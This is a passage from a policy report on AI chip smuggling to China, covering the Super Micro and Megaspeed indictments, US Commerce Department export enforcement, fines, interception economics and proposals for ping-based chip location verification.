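A dummy could fool an inspector who only compares stickers with a list, but switching it on would expose it. It is unclear whether the dummies deceived either set of inspectors. Prosecutors brought charges about three months after the December inspection, so investigators may already have had doubts at the time. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before the charges.

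### Shuwei Shao and the orders for Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 the court unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman. Prosecutors describe Shao as the owner and chief executive of a Chinese electronics company affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). One of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

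Shao allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. The indictment includes a photograph of Shao and Liaw visiting the manufacturer's office in California around early January 2025.

Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. According to Inquisitr's account of the indictment, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed had not become a customer because it failed compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly.

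If these allegations are true, Super Micro's compliance hold blocked a company by name, as designed, but still failed because an executive looked for another name to order under.

Prosecutors say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, including a conglomerate in China. A "tie" could mean anything from military ownership to a supply contract, and it is unclear how many servers went to these customers. The allegation is still much more serious than the small university purchases in Chinese procurement records, because it concerns orders for hundreds of servers at a time.

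Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press report, calls the new indictment the Trump administration's "most definitive allegation to date" that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling. But the indictment charges only individuals, so Megaspeed will not have to answer the allegation in court unless prosecutors charge it too.

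### The guilty plea and the trial

| Defendant | Nationality | Alleged role | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71 | American | Directed Company-1's orders; sought orders from Shao | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53 | Taiwanese | Directed Company-1's orders with Liaw | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44 | Taiwanese | Arranged orders; staged dummy servers | Pleaded guilty; awaiting sentence |
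| Shuwei "Sam" Shao, 52 | Chinese | Financed orders; arranged shipment to China | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

Liaw, Chang and Shao each face charges of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The first charge has the longest maximum sentence, 20 years.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the same three conspiracy counts and one count of obstructing justice, which probably concerns the staged inspection. According to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence Sun in September 2027.

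The plea settles Sun's own guilt and is the strongest evidence so far that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew. To prove that, prosecutors would need Sun's testimony or documents. Courts often wait to sentence a cooperating defendant until after they have testified at trial, so the late sentencing date is consistent with cooperation, but it is unclear whether Sun has agreed to testify.

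Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved his trial from November to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. Liaw is free on bail. His lawyers declined to comment on the new indictment, so the details of his defence are not yet public.

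The main question at trial will probably be what Liaw knew about where the servers were going. If the reported message naming Megaspeed as the real buyer is genuine, it shows that Liaw knew the paperwork was false. But Megaspeed is a Singapore company, and Liaw could argue that he thought the servers would stay in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the defendants also used encrypted apps to discuss where in China to send the servers and how to hide the scheme from the US authorities. If Liaw took part in those conversations, they would be good evidence that he knew the servers were going to China and that the exports were illegal.

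### Super Micro's position

Super Micro said in March that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the investigation. Liaw left the board that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). The company dismissed Sun and has cut ties with the other two. In August it said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, and in December it blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process.

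This fits the indictment, in which prosecutors describe the compliance team as a target of the deception. But "rogue" understates the seniority of a group that included a co-founder and director. Blaming rogue employees also isn't a complete legal defence, because US prosecutors can hold a company criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit, even when they break its rules. Super Micro made the sales and presumably profited from them. Prosecutors have discretion over whether to charge a company, and they usually give it credit for cooperating. The subpoena shows that a grand jury wanted Super Micro's records, but it doesn't establish that the company is a target.

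### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed came under suspicion well before the indictment that names it. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory accounted for only about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, with buyers elsewhere in Asia, or in places Nvidia did not visit.

The count of 86,000 might even be too high. A box with the right serial number may contain no working chips, as with the alleged dummy servers, although there is no known allegation that Megaspeed used dummies. The count's reliability depends on whether Nvidia's staff switched on the servers or only counted boxes.

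A conviction in New York might not explain what happened to the missing chips, because the alleged orders through Shao and the Japanese company were in other firms' names.

The US and Singapore governments published accounts of their inquiries in November 2026. The Department of Justice (2026) said it does not usually comment on open investigations but was doing so to correct "inaccurate information". The Business Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says it began in 2024* (2026) gives most of the dates for the US inquiry.

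| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after its monitoring finds suspicious activity |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens its own investigation; Super Micro blocks Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS officials visit the company |
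| February 2026 | Singapore finds insufficient evidence against Megaspeed's former chief executive |
| 8 December 2026 | US prosecutors allege that servers went to China on Megaspeed's behalf |

On 24 June 2025, BIS carried out a post-shipment verification, in which officials check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Megaspeed agreed to it voluntarily. BIS made the visit in Singapore with local police, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But the servers that Singapore was investigating had already gone on to Malaysia, so officials in Singapore could look at documents and question executives but could not see whether the servers were still in Malaysian data centres.

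Megaspeed says it does "legitimate and lawful business" and has systems for complying with US export rules. It has also said it is conducting an internal inquiry.

### Singapore's findings

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it learned only on the day of the June visit that American authorities were interested in Megaspeed. By then Singapore had been investigating the company for about four months and the United States for at least six. Each government had access to evidence the other lacked. Singapore could question executives and examine local declarations, while the American authorities could get records from Nvidia and Super Micro.

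On the same day, Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive and chair, and impounded her passport. They suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers and wanted to know whether the servers had left Malaysia.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations, but they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, barred her from returning and handed back her passport. She left on 26 February, three weeks before the first American indictment became public.

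The ministry partly blames a lack of information from abroad. It says that Super Micro offered only limited cooperation, that Singapore raised this with American officials in July 2025 and repeatedly from September, and that Washington provided little help. Super Micro's statements that it is cooperating could still be accurate if they refer to cooperation with US investigators.

Super Micro's records matter because a fraud case in Singapore depends on what a buyer told the supplier. The American allegations could complicate such a case, because if Liaw knew who the real buyer was, a defendant might argue that Super Micro was not deceived. Prosecutors could answer that the buyer deceived the compliance staff who approved the sales.

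The finding on Alice Huang concerns only one person and one kind of offence under Singapore law, so it does not clear Megaspeed. As of 12 November 2026, police were still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom had been in Singapore since the inquiry began. The messages in the new US indictment could give Singapore some of the evidence it lacked, if American prosecutors share the originals.

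### The pause in the Commerce inquiry

Reports differ on why the Commerce Department stopped its own inquiry into Megaspeed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the department halted after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department, which was conducting a criminal investigation.

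Both could be true. An agency that can impose civil penalties often stands aside for a criminal case, partly to avoid alerting suspects or interviewing witnesses twice. The order of events would help settle the matter. If Nvidia's lawyer complained first and Commerce stopped before the Justice Department asked for the case, it would look as if the company had influenced an investigation into one of its own customers. If the Justice Department's request came first, the lawyer's complaint may have made no difference.

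Later events partly support the more innocent explanation. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 8 December that the investigation behind the new indictment had lasted more than a year. But a criminal case would not necessarily have prevented Commerce from restricting Megaspeed in the meantime. The company was still not on the department's trade blacklist on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the department's handling of the matter.

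Other claims about Megaspeed also rest on unnamed officials. On the day of the new indictment, the New York Times reported, citing US intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. American officials have also accused Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The indictment does not name her, but a person familiar with the case told Reuters that she is its "Owner-1". Prosecutors have not charged her. If the intelligence claims are right, the Chinese state may have been involved in the largest known smuggling operation, though the published charges do not establish that.

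### What Nvidia knew

Nvidia had reason to look closely at Megaspeed from the start. In testimony that a House committee released on 7 December 2026, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, said the company had reviewed Megaspeed as a prospective customer. Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure "raised no serious concerns", in the words of Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026).

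Megaspeed's unclear ownership was a bigger problem than its lack of revenue, which alone would not be alarming in a new cloud company. Sales to companies with Chinese parents required a licence, so without knowing who owned Megaspeed, Nvidia could not be sure that the sales were legal, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

Nvidia learned from the May 2025 records request that the government was interested in Megaspeed, and it stopped sales the following month. According to a Fortune headline on Jensen Huang's testimony, it did so because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. That was four months after Super Micro imposed its own block, and it is unclear whether Super Micro had told Nvidia of its doubts. Commerce had by then been investigating for at least four months and, as far as is known, had not asked Nvidia for the records. An earlier request might have stopped the sales sooner, but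 it might also have warned the suspects.

Blacklisting Megaspeed did not change Nvidia's public position on smuggling. Gizmodo noted that the company was still calling reports of such schemes "far-fetched" in December 2025. Sun allegedly staged dummy servers for the Commerce Department that same month. After the first indictment, Nvidia stressed strict compliance and said it did not support diverted systems, according to the news agency UNB.

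Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told Nvidia to preserve all relevant documents. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them or would do so.

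Those are statements about belief, but "knowledge" under the export regulations also covers awareness of a high probability that something is true. A company that had strong warning signs and asked no further questions could be liable even if its executives believed the customer was honest. Whether Nvidia had such signs before May 2025 depends on what its staff found when they reviewed Megaspeed and visited its sites.

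Huang also testified under oath that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from leakage by its "customer's customer's customer", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. That description fits Company-1, which bought from Super Micro rather than from Nvidia. It fits Megaspeed less well, since Nvidia itself had vetted the company and later inventoried its sites.

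Huang told the senators that Nvidia would keep investigating Megaspeed and had created a chief compliance officer role and a board committee on export controls. Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Nvidia has not admitted any violation, but in early December it told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that its quarterly report would be late because it was examining possible export control violations and reviewing its disclosures.

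## How does the US Commerce Department enforce the rules, and does it deter?

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, inspects exported goods abroad, detains suspicious shipments, blacklists companies and fines those that break the rules. In mid-2025 it had about 150 criminal investigators and 12 officers abroad, and it has been hiring since. Its fines are now large enough to worry established companies, but smugglers have less to fear. Known seizures amount to well under 1% of the estimated trade, and even a low-markup deal could stay profitable until the authorities stopped about a fifth of shipments.

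### Inspections abroad

An end-use check is a visit to a foreign buyer. BIS makes a few of these visits before it licenses a sale, but nearly all take place after the goods have shipped. Analysts in the United States use trade records, licences and intelligence reports to pick shipments, and export control officers based at embassies and consulates inspect the goods. BIS rates the check "favourable" if the goods are there and the buyer is using them as agreed, "unfavourable" if there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" if the buyer refuses access or the officer cannot find the goods. After a bad result, analysts are supposed to put the buyer on a watch list or pass the case to investigators.

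BIS used this tool at Megaspeed in June 2025, though in Singapore rather than at the Malaysian data centres. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) notes that BIS normally notifies the foreign government, the company or both before a visit. This is another weakness, because notice gives a dishonest buyer time to borrow servers or set up fakes, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

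The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, up from about 1,440 the year before. Twelve officers stationed abroad did 88% of them, an average of about 135 each, or roughly one every two working days.

BIS doesn't break that total down by region, so Southeast Asia's share is uncertain. Of the ten cities where BIS had officers in mid-2025, only Singapore is in the region. If one officer there did an average number of checks, Southeast Asia got about 7% of the total, plus any checks by visiting agents. That would be a small share, given that most of the known large smuggling schemes allegedly ran through the region.

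In fiscal 2024 BIS selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check, or about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). But more checks there would do little to stop servers being smuggled through Malaysia, because American records list them as deliveries to Malaysia.

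The auditors were more worried about what BIS did with the checks it had approved. Of the 642 checks approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in the agency's case system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases, BIS had not added a buyer to its watch list after a bad result. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and said it was acting on them.

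The other audit, of controls on Russia and Belarus, found that analysts searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. Most of those interviewed did not know about or did not use the agency's document on which shipments to prioritise. One searched records from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. The audit covered 2022 and 2023 and did not cover AI chips, but BIS uses the same case system for checks on China. Choosing the right places to check matters a great deal for chips, because one visit to a data centre can cover thousands of servers.

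### Warnings, guidance and detained shipments

BIS can also send a company a warning letter, which alleges a violation without imposing a penalty. It sent 455 in fiscal 2025 but does not say how many concerned AI chips.

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department published guidance to help sellers spot orders that might lead to advanced chips being diverted. Such guidance creates no new offence, but it has some legal force because a seller that ignores a published warning sign will find it harder to claim it didn't know.

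BIS similarly argued that Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, had "reason to know" that a customer was an alias of a Chinese military university. Cadence also kept exporting to a linked organisation after its own lawyers had noticed the warning signs, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Detaining a shipment is the most direct way to stop smuggled chips. BIS detained 705 shipments of all kinds in fiscal 2025 and seized 232. The detained shipments included 256 chips that Alan Hsu tried to send through Atlanta. Once a server has left the United States, though, BIS usually needs a foreign customs service to stop it.

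### The Entity List and denial orders

BIS added 142 organisations to the Entity List in 2025 but none in the first half of 2026. On 23 November 2026 it announced that it was adding Megaspeed (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The action covers seven companies, with three in Malaysia, three in Singapore and one in Thailand. Exporters need a licence to send them any goods under US export jurisdiction, and BIS will normally refuse it.

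Adding a company to the Entity List requires much less proof than a conviction. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, and did not find that any diversion had occurred. The agency could therefore have listed Megaspeed without proving where its missing chips went. It listed the company 17 months after its agents visited, long after Nvidia and Super Micro had stopped selling to it, so the listing mainly binds other suppliers.

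It also applies only to the companies named. The suspended rule on affiliates would automatically extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Until that rule takes effect, a new subsidiary is not covered unless BIS finds it and adds it to the list. A front company with a different owner on paper would escape the restrictions even with the rule in effect.

A denial order bars a person or company from taking part in American exports. BIS issued 29 in fiscal 2025 to people and companies convicted of crimes. Probably none of them was an AI chip smuggler, since prosecutors described Hsu's conviction in October 2025, after that fiscal year ended, as the first in an AI diversion case. A denial order could stop a convicted trader from openly returning to the business, but it does little against someone who buys through other people's companies.

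### Fines and the sales behind them

The largest recent fine was the $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay in February 2026 for shipping chipmaking equipment through South Korea to a customer on the Entity List. The law limits civil fines to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. BIS imposed the maximum, so the sales were worth about $126 million.

Cadence paid $140 million in combined civil and criminal penalties, and the German company Bosch paid $36 million over sensors and software for Huawei. None of the three cases concerned AI chips, and in each one BIS could identify an established company with records and the money to pay.

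A fine of twice the value of the sales can deter a company even if the chance of paying it is fairly small. For a server maker with a 10% profit margin, a sale to a smuggler loses money on average if the chance of a maximum fine is above 5%. For a chip designer with a 70% margin, the chance has to be above 35%. Both thresholds would be higher if BIS settled for less than the maximum, and lower if they included the damage that an investigation does to a company's share price and future sales.

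In February 2026 the head of export enforcement, David Peters, told Congress that the limits on fines were too low. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, contrasted the $374,000 limit with a penalty of about $1.2 million per transaction for illegal arms exports. But the $374,000 limit applies only to sales worth less than $187,000, above which the maximum fine is twice the value of the sale. A single H100 server costs more than $187,000. Raising the $374,000 limit to $1.2 million would affect only deals of up to about two servers. To increase the maximum fine on a large order, Congress would have to raise the multiple above two.

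Fines also come late. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the inspector general. By then the chips may be two generations old, and a shell company can disappear before BIS fines it.

The administration often cites its total penalties, which rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, as proof of tougher enforcement. But 2024 was an unusually low year. In April 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million. Cadence accounts for more than 40% of the 2025 total. A few large settlements can multiply the total without preventing any chip smuggling.

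### Staff, money and intelligence

Peters testified that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was stepping up enforcement "in all areas" but that its resources were "spread thin". The bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) gives the average workload as 23 cases per agent in one passage and 26 in another. Agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security usually have six to ten.

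Congress gave BIS about $44 million more for fiscal 2026, well short of the $112 million the agency had requested. BIS's fiscal 2027 request is larger still. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, it includes 290 more agents and 40 more officers abroad.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
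| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | about 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Officers abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The budget he was defending would slightly more than double the unit's positions (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that fines would cover the cost of the new agents (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). They probably would, since penalties have averaged $3.3 million per agent per year since 2012. But an agency that has to justify its budget this way has a reason to pursue large companies rather than smugglers who are unable to pay.

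Hiring more agents would not solve all of BIS's enforcement problems. A December 2024 Senate report criticised the agency for having too few China specialists and Chinese speakers on its enforcement staff (Fortune, 2024). CNAS's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) argues that BIS mostly reacts to violations after they happen and gets only ad hoc help from intelligence agencies. It proposes placing intelligence staff alongside the agency's lawyers and engineers. BIS would also need more secure offices and classified workstations.

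Megaspeed is a partial counterexample. Commerce identified the company through its own monitoring in 2024, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), but investigators did not ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025. This delay after detection suggests that better intelligence would help only if BIS also had the staff and the will to act on it quickly.

Another complaint is that BIS has stepped up enforcement while engaging less with the companies it relies on, a point made in both Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). BIS did answer about 35,500 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, more than the year before. But answering questions doesn't replace training, because a small reseller that has never heard of the chip rules won't call to ask about them.

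### The break-even interception rate

How much enforcement would make smuggling unprofitable? A simple calculation gives a starting point. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for a cost C and resells them at a mark-up m, so that a successful delivery brings in (1 + m)C. The authorities intercept a share p of shipments, and the smuggler loses those goods completely. The average profit per shipment is

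(1 − p)(1 + m)C − C

which falls to zero when p = m/(1 + m). For the broker called Mike, whose chips resold at a mark-up of 28%, the break-even rate is about 22%. For Leslie Zhou's chips, at 106%, it is about 51%.

These figures are too high in one respect, because they exclude the smugglers' other costs. If those costs were 10% of the purchase price in Mike's deal, the deal would break even at an interception rate of 14%.

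If the authorities intercept more shipments, smugglers can also raise resale prices to cover the losses. The table gives the lowest price at which they could resell a $270,000 server without losing money on average, ignoring other costs.

| Share of shipments intercepted | Minimum resale price |
|---|---|
| 1% | $273,000 |
| 10% | $300,000 |
| 22% | $346,000 |
| 51% | $551,000 |
| 80% | $1,350,000 |

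In the deals of 2024 and 2025, Chinese buyers paid about $400,000 for eight chips, enough for smugglers to break even if about a third of their shipments were intercepted. In November 2026, asking prices for B300 servers were five to six times the American price. If buyers paid that much, smugglers could break even with 80% or more of shipments intercepted. Interception therefore works partly like a tax, reducing what a buyer gets for a given budget. It drives out start-ups and universities well before it drives out a state or a large AI company.

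The calculation also leaves out prison and fines. These make smuggling less attractive at any interception rate, but the people who face them are not the ones who lose the goods. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Hong Kong firm sent the deposit for Hsu's largest order, so buyers in Asia bore much of the financial risk while the people in Texas and New York risked prison. American prosecutors can rarely reach the financiers. The brokers they can reach may be working for a commission, and would ask for more if they expected to go to prison.

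Smugglers also benefit from spreading their risk. A network with a hundred small shipments can treat a 10% interception rate as a predictable cost, whereas a trader with only one shipment can lose everything. Splitting a large order among several brokers also limits how much any one arrest reveals.

Epoch AI's 25% detection rate should not be compared with the break-even rates to conclude that smuggling is barely profitable, because it includes chips discovered long after delivery. In the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, for example, the servers had allegedly disappeared before anyone intervened. By the time such a deal is discovered, the smuggler has already been paid, though they may still face arrest and the confiscation of profits.

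The interception rate seems to be far lower. In Operation Gatekeeper, agents seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, equivalent to roughly 1,500 chips. Malaysia's two airport seizures add about 800 and the Florida case about 130. The total is about 2,400 chips, or 0.5% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025. Even if secret seizures were ten times as large as the public ones, the rate would be only about 6%.

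By this measure, losing goods barely deters smuggling. The threat of prison may deter more, but it is too early to tell. Smuggling apparently grew in 2025, but the first American arrests in the cases described here became public only that August, so traders planned most of the year's shipments before they could have learned from the arrests.

### Tougher prosecutions, looser rules

While prosecutors have pursued smugglers, the administration has also used the chip rules as a bargaining tool. It suspended the affiliates rule in response to trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier, and in January 2026 it opened the way for licensed H200 sales. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, criticised Commerce for a year of uncertainty over sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, and noted that orders from Southeast Asia surged during that year.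 BIS later insisted that the old requirement had applied all along, but that is of little use if sellers and buyers believed otherwise at the time.

At the July 2026 hearing, members of Congress asked Kessler why BIS had issued so few new rules and listings. Kessler replied that more regulation did not mean more national security and that enforcement mattered more, according to the Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI*. The administration can also point to BIS's statement that it granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025 (fewer than two a month), compared with more than 2,100 over the four years of the Biden administration (about 44 a month).

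Selling China weaker chips under licence is consistent with prosecuting people who smuggle stronger ones. Licensed sales could reduce smuggling by giving buyers a legal alternative, though Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200s to China has removed most of that benefit. CNAS argues that looser rules make enforcement more important, because someone has to check that licensed chips stay with approved customers. Those checks would add to the work of the same overstretched officers.

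The suspension of the affiliates rule is harder to defend on enforcement grounds. It helps companies that use subsidiaries to evade the controls, and its timing depends on negotiations with China, the target of those controls. Foreign firms deciding how much to spend on compliance may reasonably wonder whether a rule will still apply after the next summit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its policy in November 2026, after the Megaspeed affair became a public scandal. Within about a week, it issued its rule on rented computing power and listed Megaspeed. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements. House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access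 Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Republicans want stricter enforcement too. When Peters testified in February 2026, the hearing's chairman, Bill Huizenga, opened by citing a Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). At the Senate hearing in December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

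## Which stronger measures are proposed, and how much could they catch?

Congress is close to requiring companies to verify where exported AI chips are. As of 9 December 2026, the requirement was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which neither chamber had passed. Other proposals include surprise inspections, certified distributors, stricter checks on buyers, rewards for informants and more enforcement staff. Location checks backed by surprise inspections would probably catch the most, because they could expose a diversion within months instead of years. They would mainly stop a smuggler's later orders and would not recover chips already in China.

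### Measuring distance with a signal

In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place (a "landmark") sends a message over the internet to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, so that another machine cannot easily reply in its place. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

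Cables rarely run straight and routers add delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. These delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. Singapore is about 2,600 km from Hong Kong, so a server in Hong Kong or Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. If a server that should be in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, answers in 5 milliseconds, it is not in China.

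The method works less well near China's borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark there within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that it had been moved across the border. Ordinary network delays could use up much of that time.

According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the think tank IAPS in 2024, set out the alternative of measuring delays and concluded that this was harder to fake than GPS and precise enough for export enforcement.

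The chips already have the hardware they need to respond to a landmark server. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would only have to update the chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls them. Transformer cites research suggesting that the update might cost less than $1 million.

### CSET's assessment

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the most thorough study of the idea, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that pings and physical inspections were the most feasible. They considered pings more robust than inventory software, video inspections and mail-in inspections, and than other ways of locating a chip electronically.

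They also found that pings are more cost-effective than physical inspections and that their advantage grows as companies deploy more chips. An inspector has to travel to each new data centre, whereas a landmark can check thousands more chips at little extra cost. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial". Besides the $1 million update, someone has to run the landmarks, record where every chip should be and investigate those that fail a check.

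CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. At first, each responsible company would choose its own verification method. After a testing period, BIS could either require the methods that worked best or continue to let companies choose.

A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting any that was elsewhere. It could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. It would stay responsible when a chip changed hands, because otherwise the duty to report a diverted chip might pass to the company that had diverted it. CSET also wants an independent operator certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, for example, would have a commercial reason to accept a large customer's excuses.

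The paper is more cautious about location verification than many of its supporters. It predicts that verification would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but argues that the method's "significant shortcomings" limit its net value and have received too little attention.

### What location checks would catch

A missing reply is harder to interpret than a slow one. A server that doesn't answer may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network its owner keeps off the internet. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that pings also reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

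If 2 million tracked chips were abroad and 1% of them missed a monthly check for innocent reasons, that would be 20,000 chips a month. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 implies that smugglers moved about 23,000 chips a month, so investigators looking at individual chips would struggle to tell smuggled chips from faulty ones. But faults tend to be scattered across many owners, so investigators would have a much better lead if 2,000 servers from one customer never came online.

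People with physical access to a chip could also try to undermine the check by extracting the chip's secret key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, so it is unclear how well it would work on millions.

Even an imperfect system could have limited the largest alleged scheme. The pass-through company in the Super Micro case bought about $2.5 billion of servers over two years, or roughly $100 million a month if the orders were evenly spread. If suppliers had stopped selling to the company after three months because of missing replies, it would have received about $300 million of servers, or one-eighth of the total.

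This calculation assumes that officials act quickly, but BIS took 17 months after visiting Megaspeed to put it on the Entity List. Smugglers would also adapt, for example by using many front companies and abandoning each one before anyone noticed its servers were missing. They would then have to persuade suppliers to keep accepting new customers, so location checks would work better alongside stricter checks on buyers.

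Location verification can't cover chips already in China, because their owners would have to install the firmware update and connect the chips to the landmarks. The main bill before Congress also exempts chips sold for use inside the United States, although smugglers have bought chips from American suppliers and then exported them.

### Is it technically possible?

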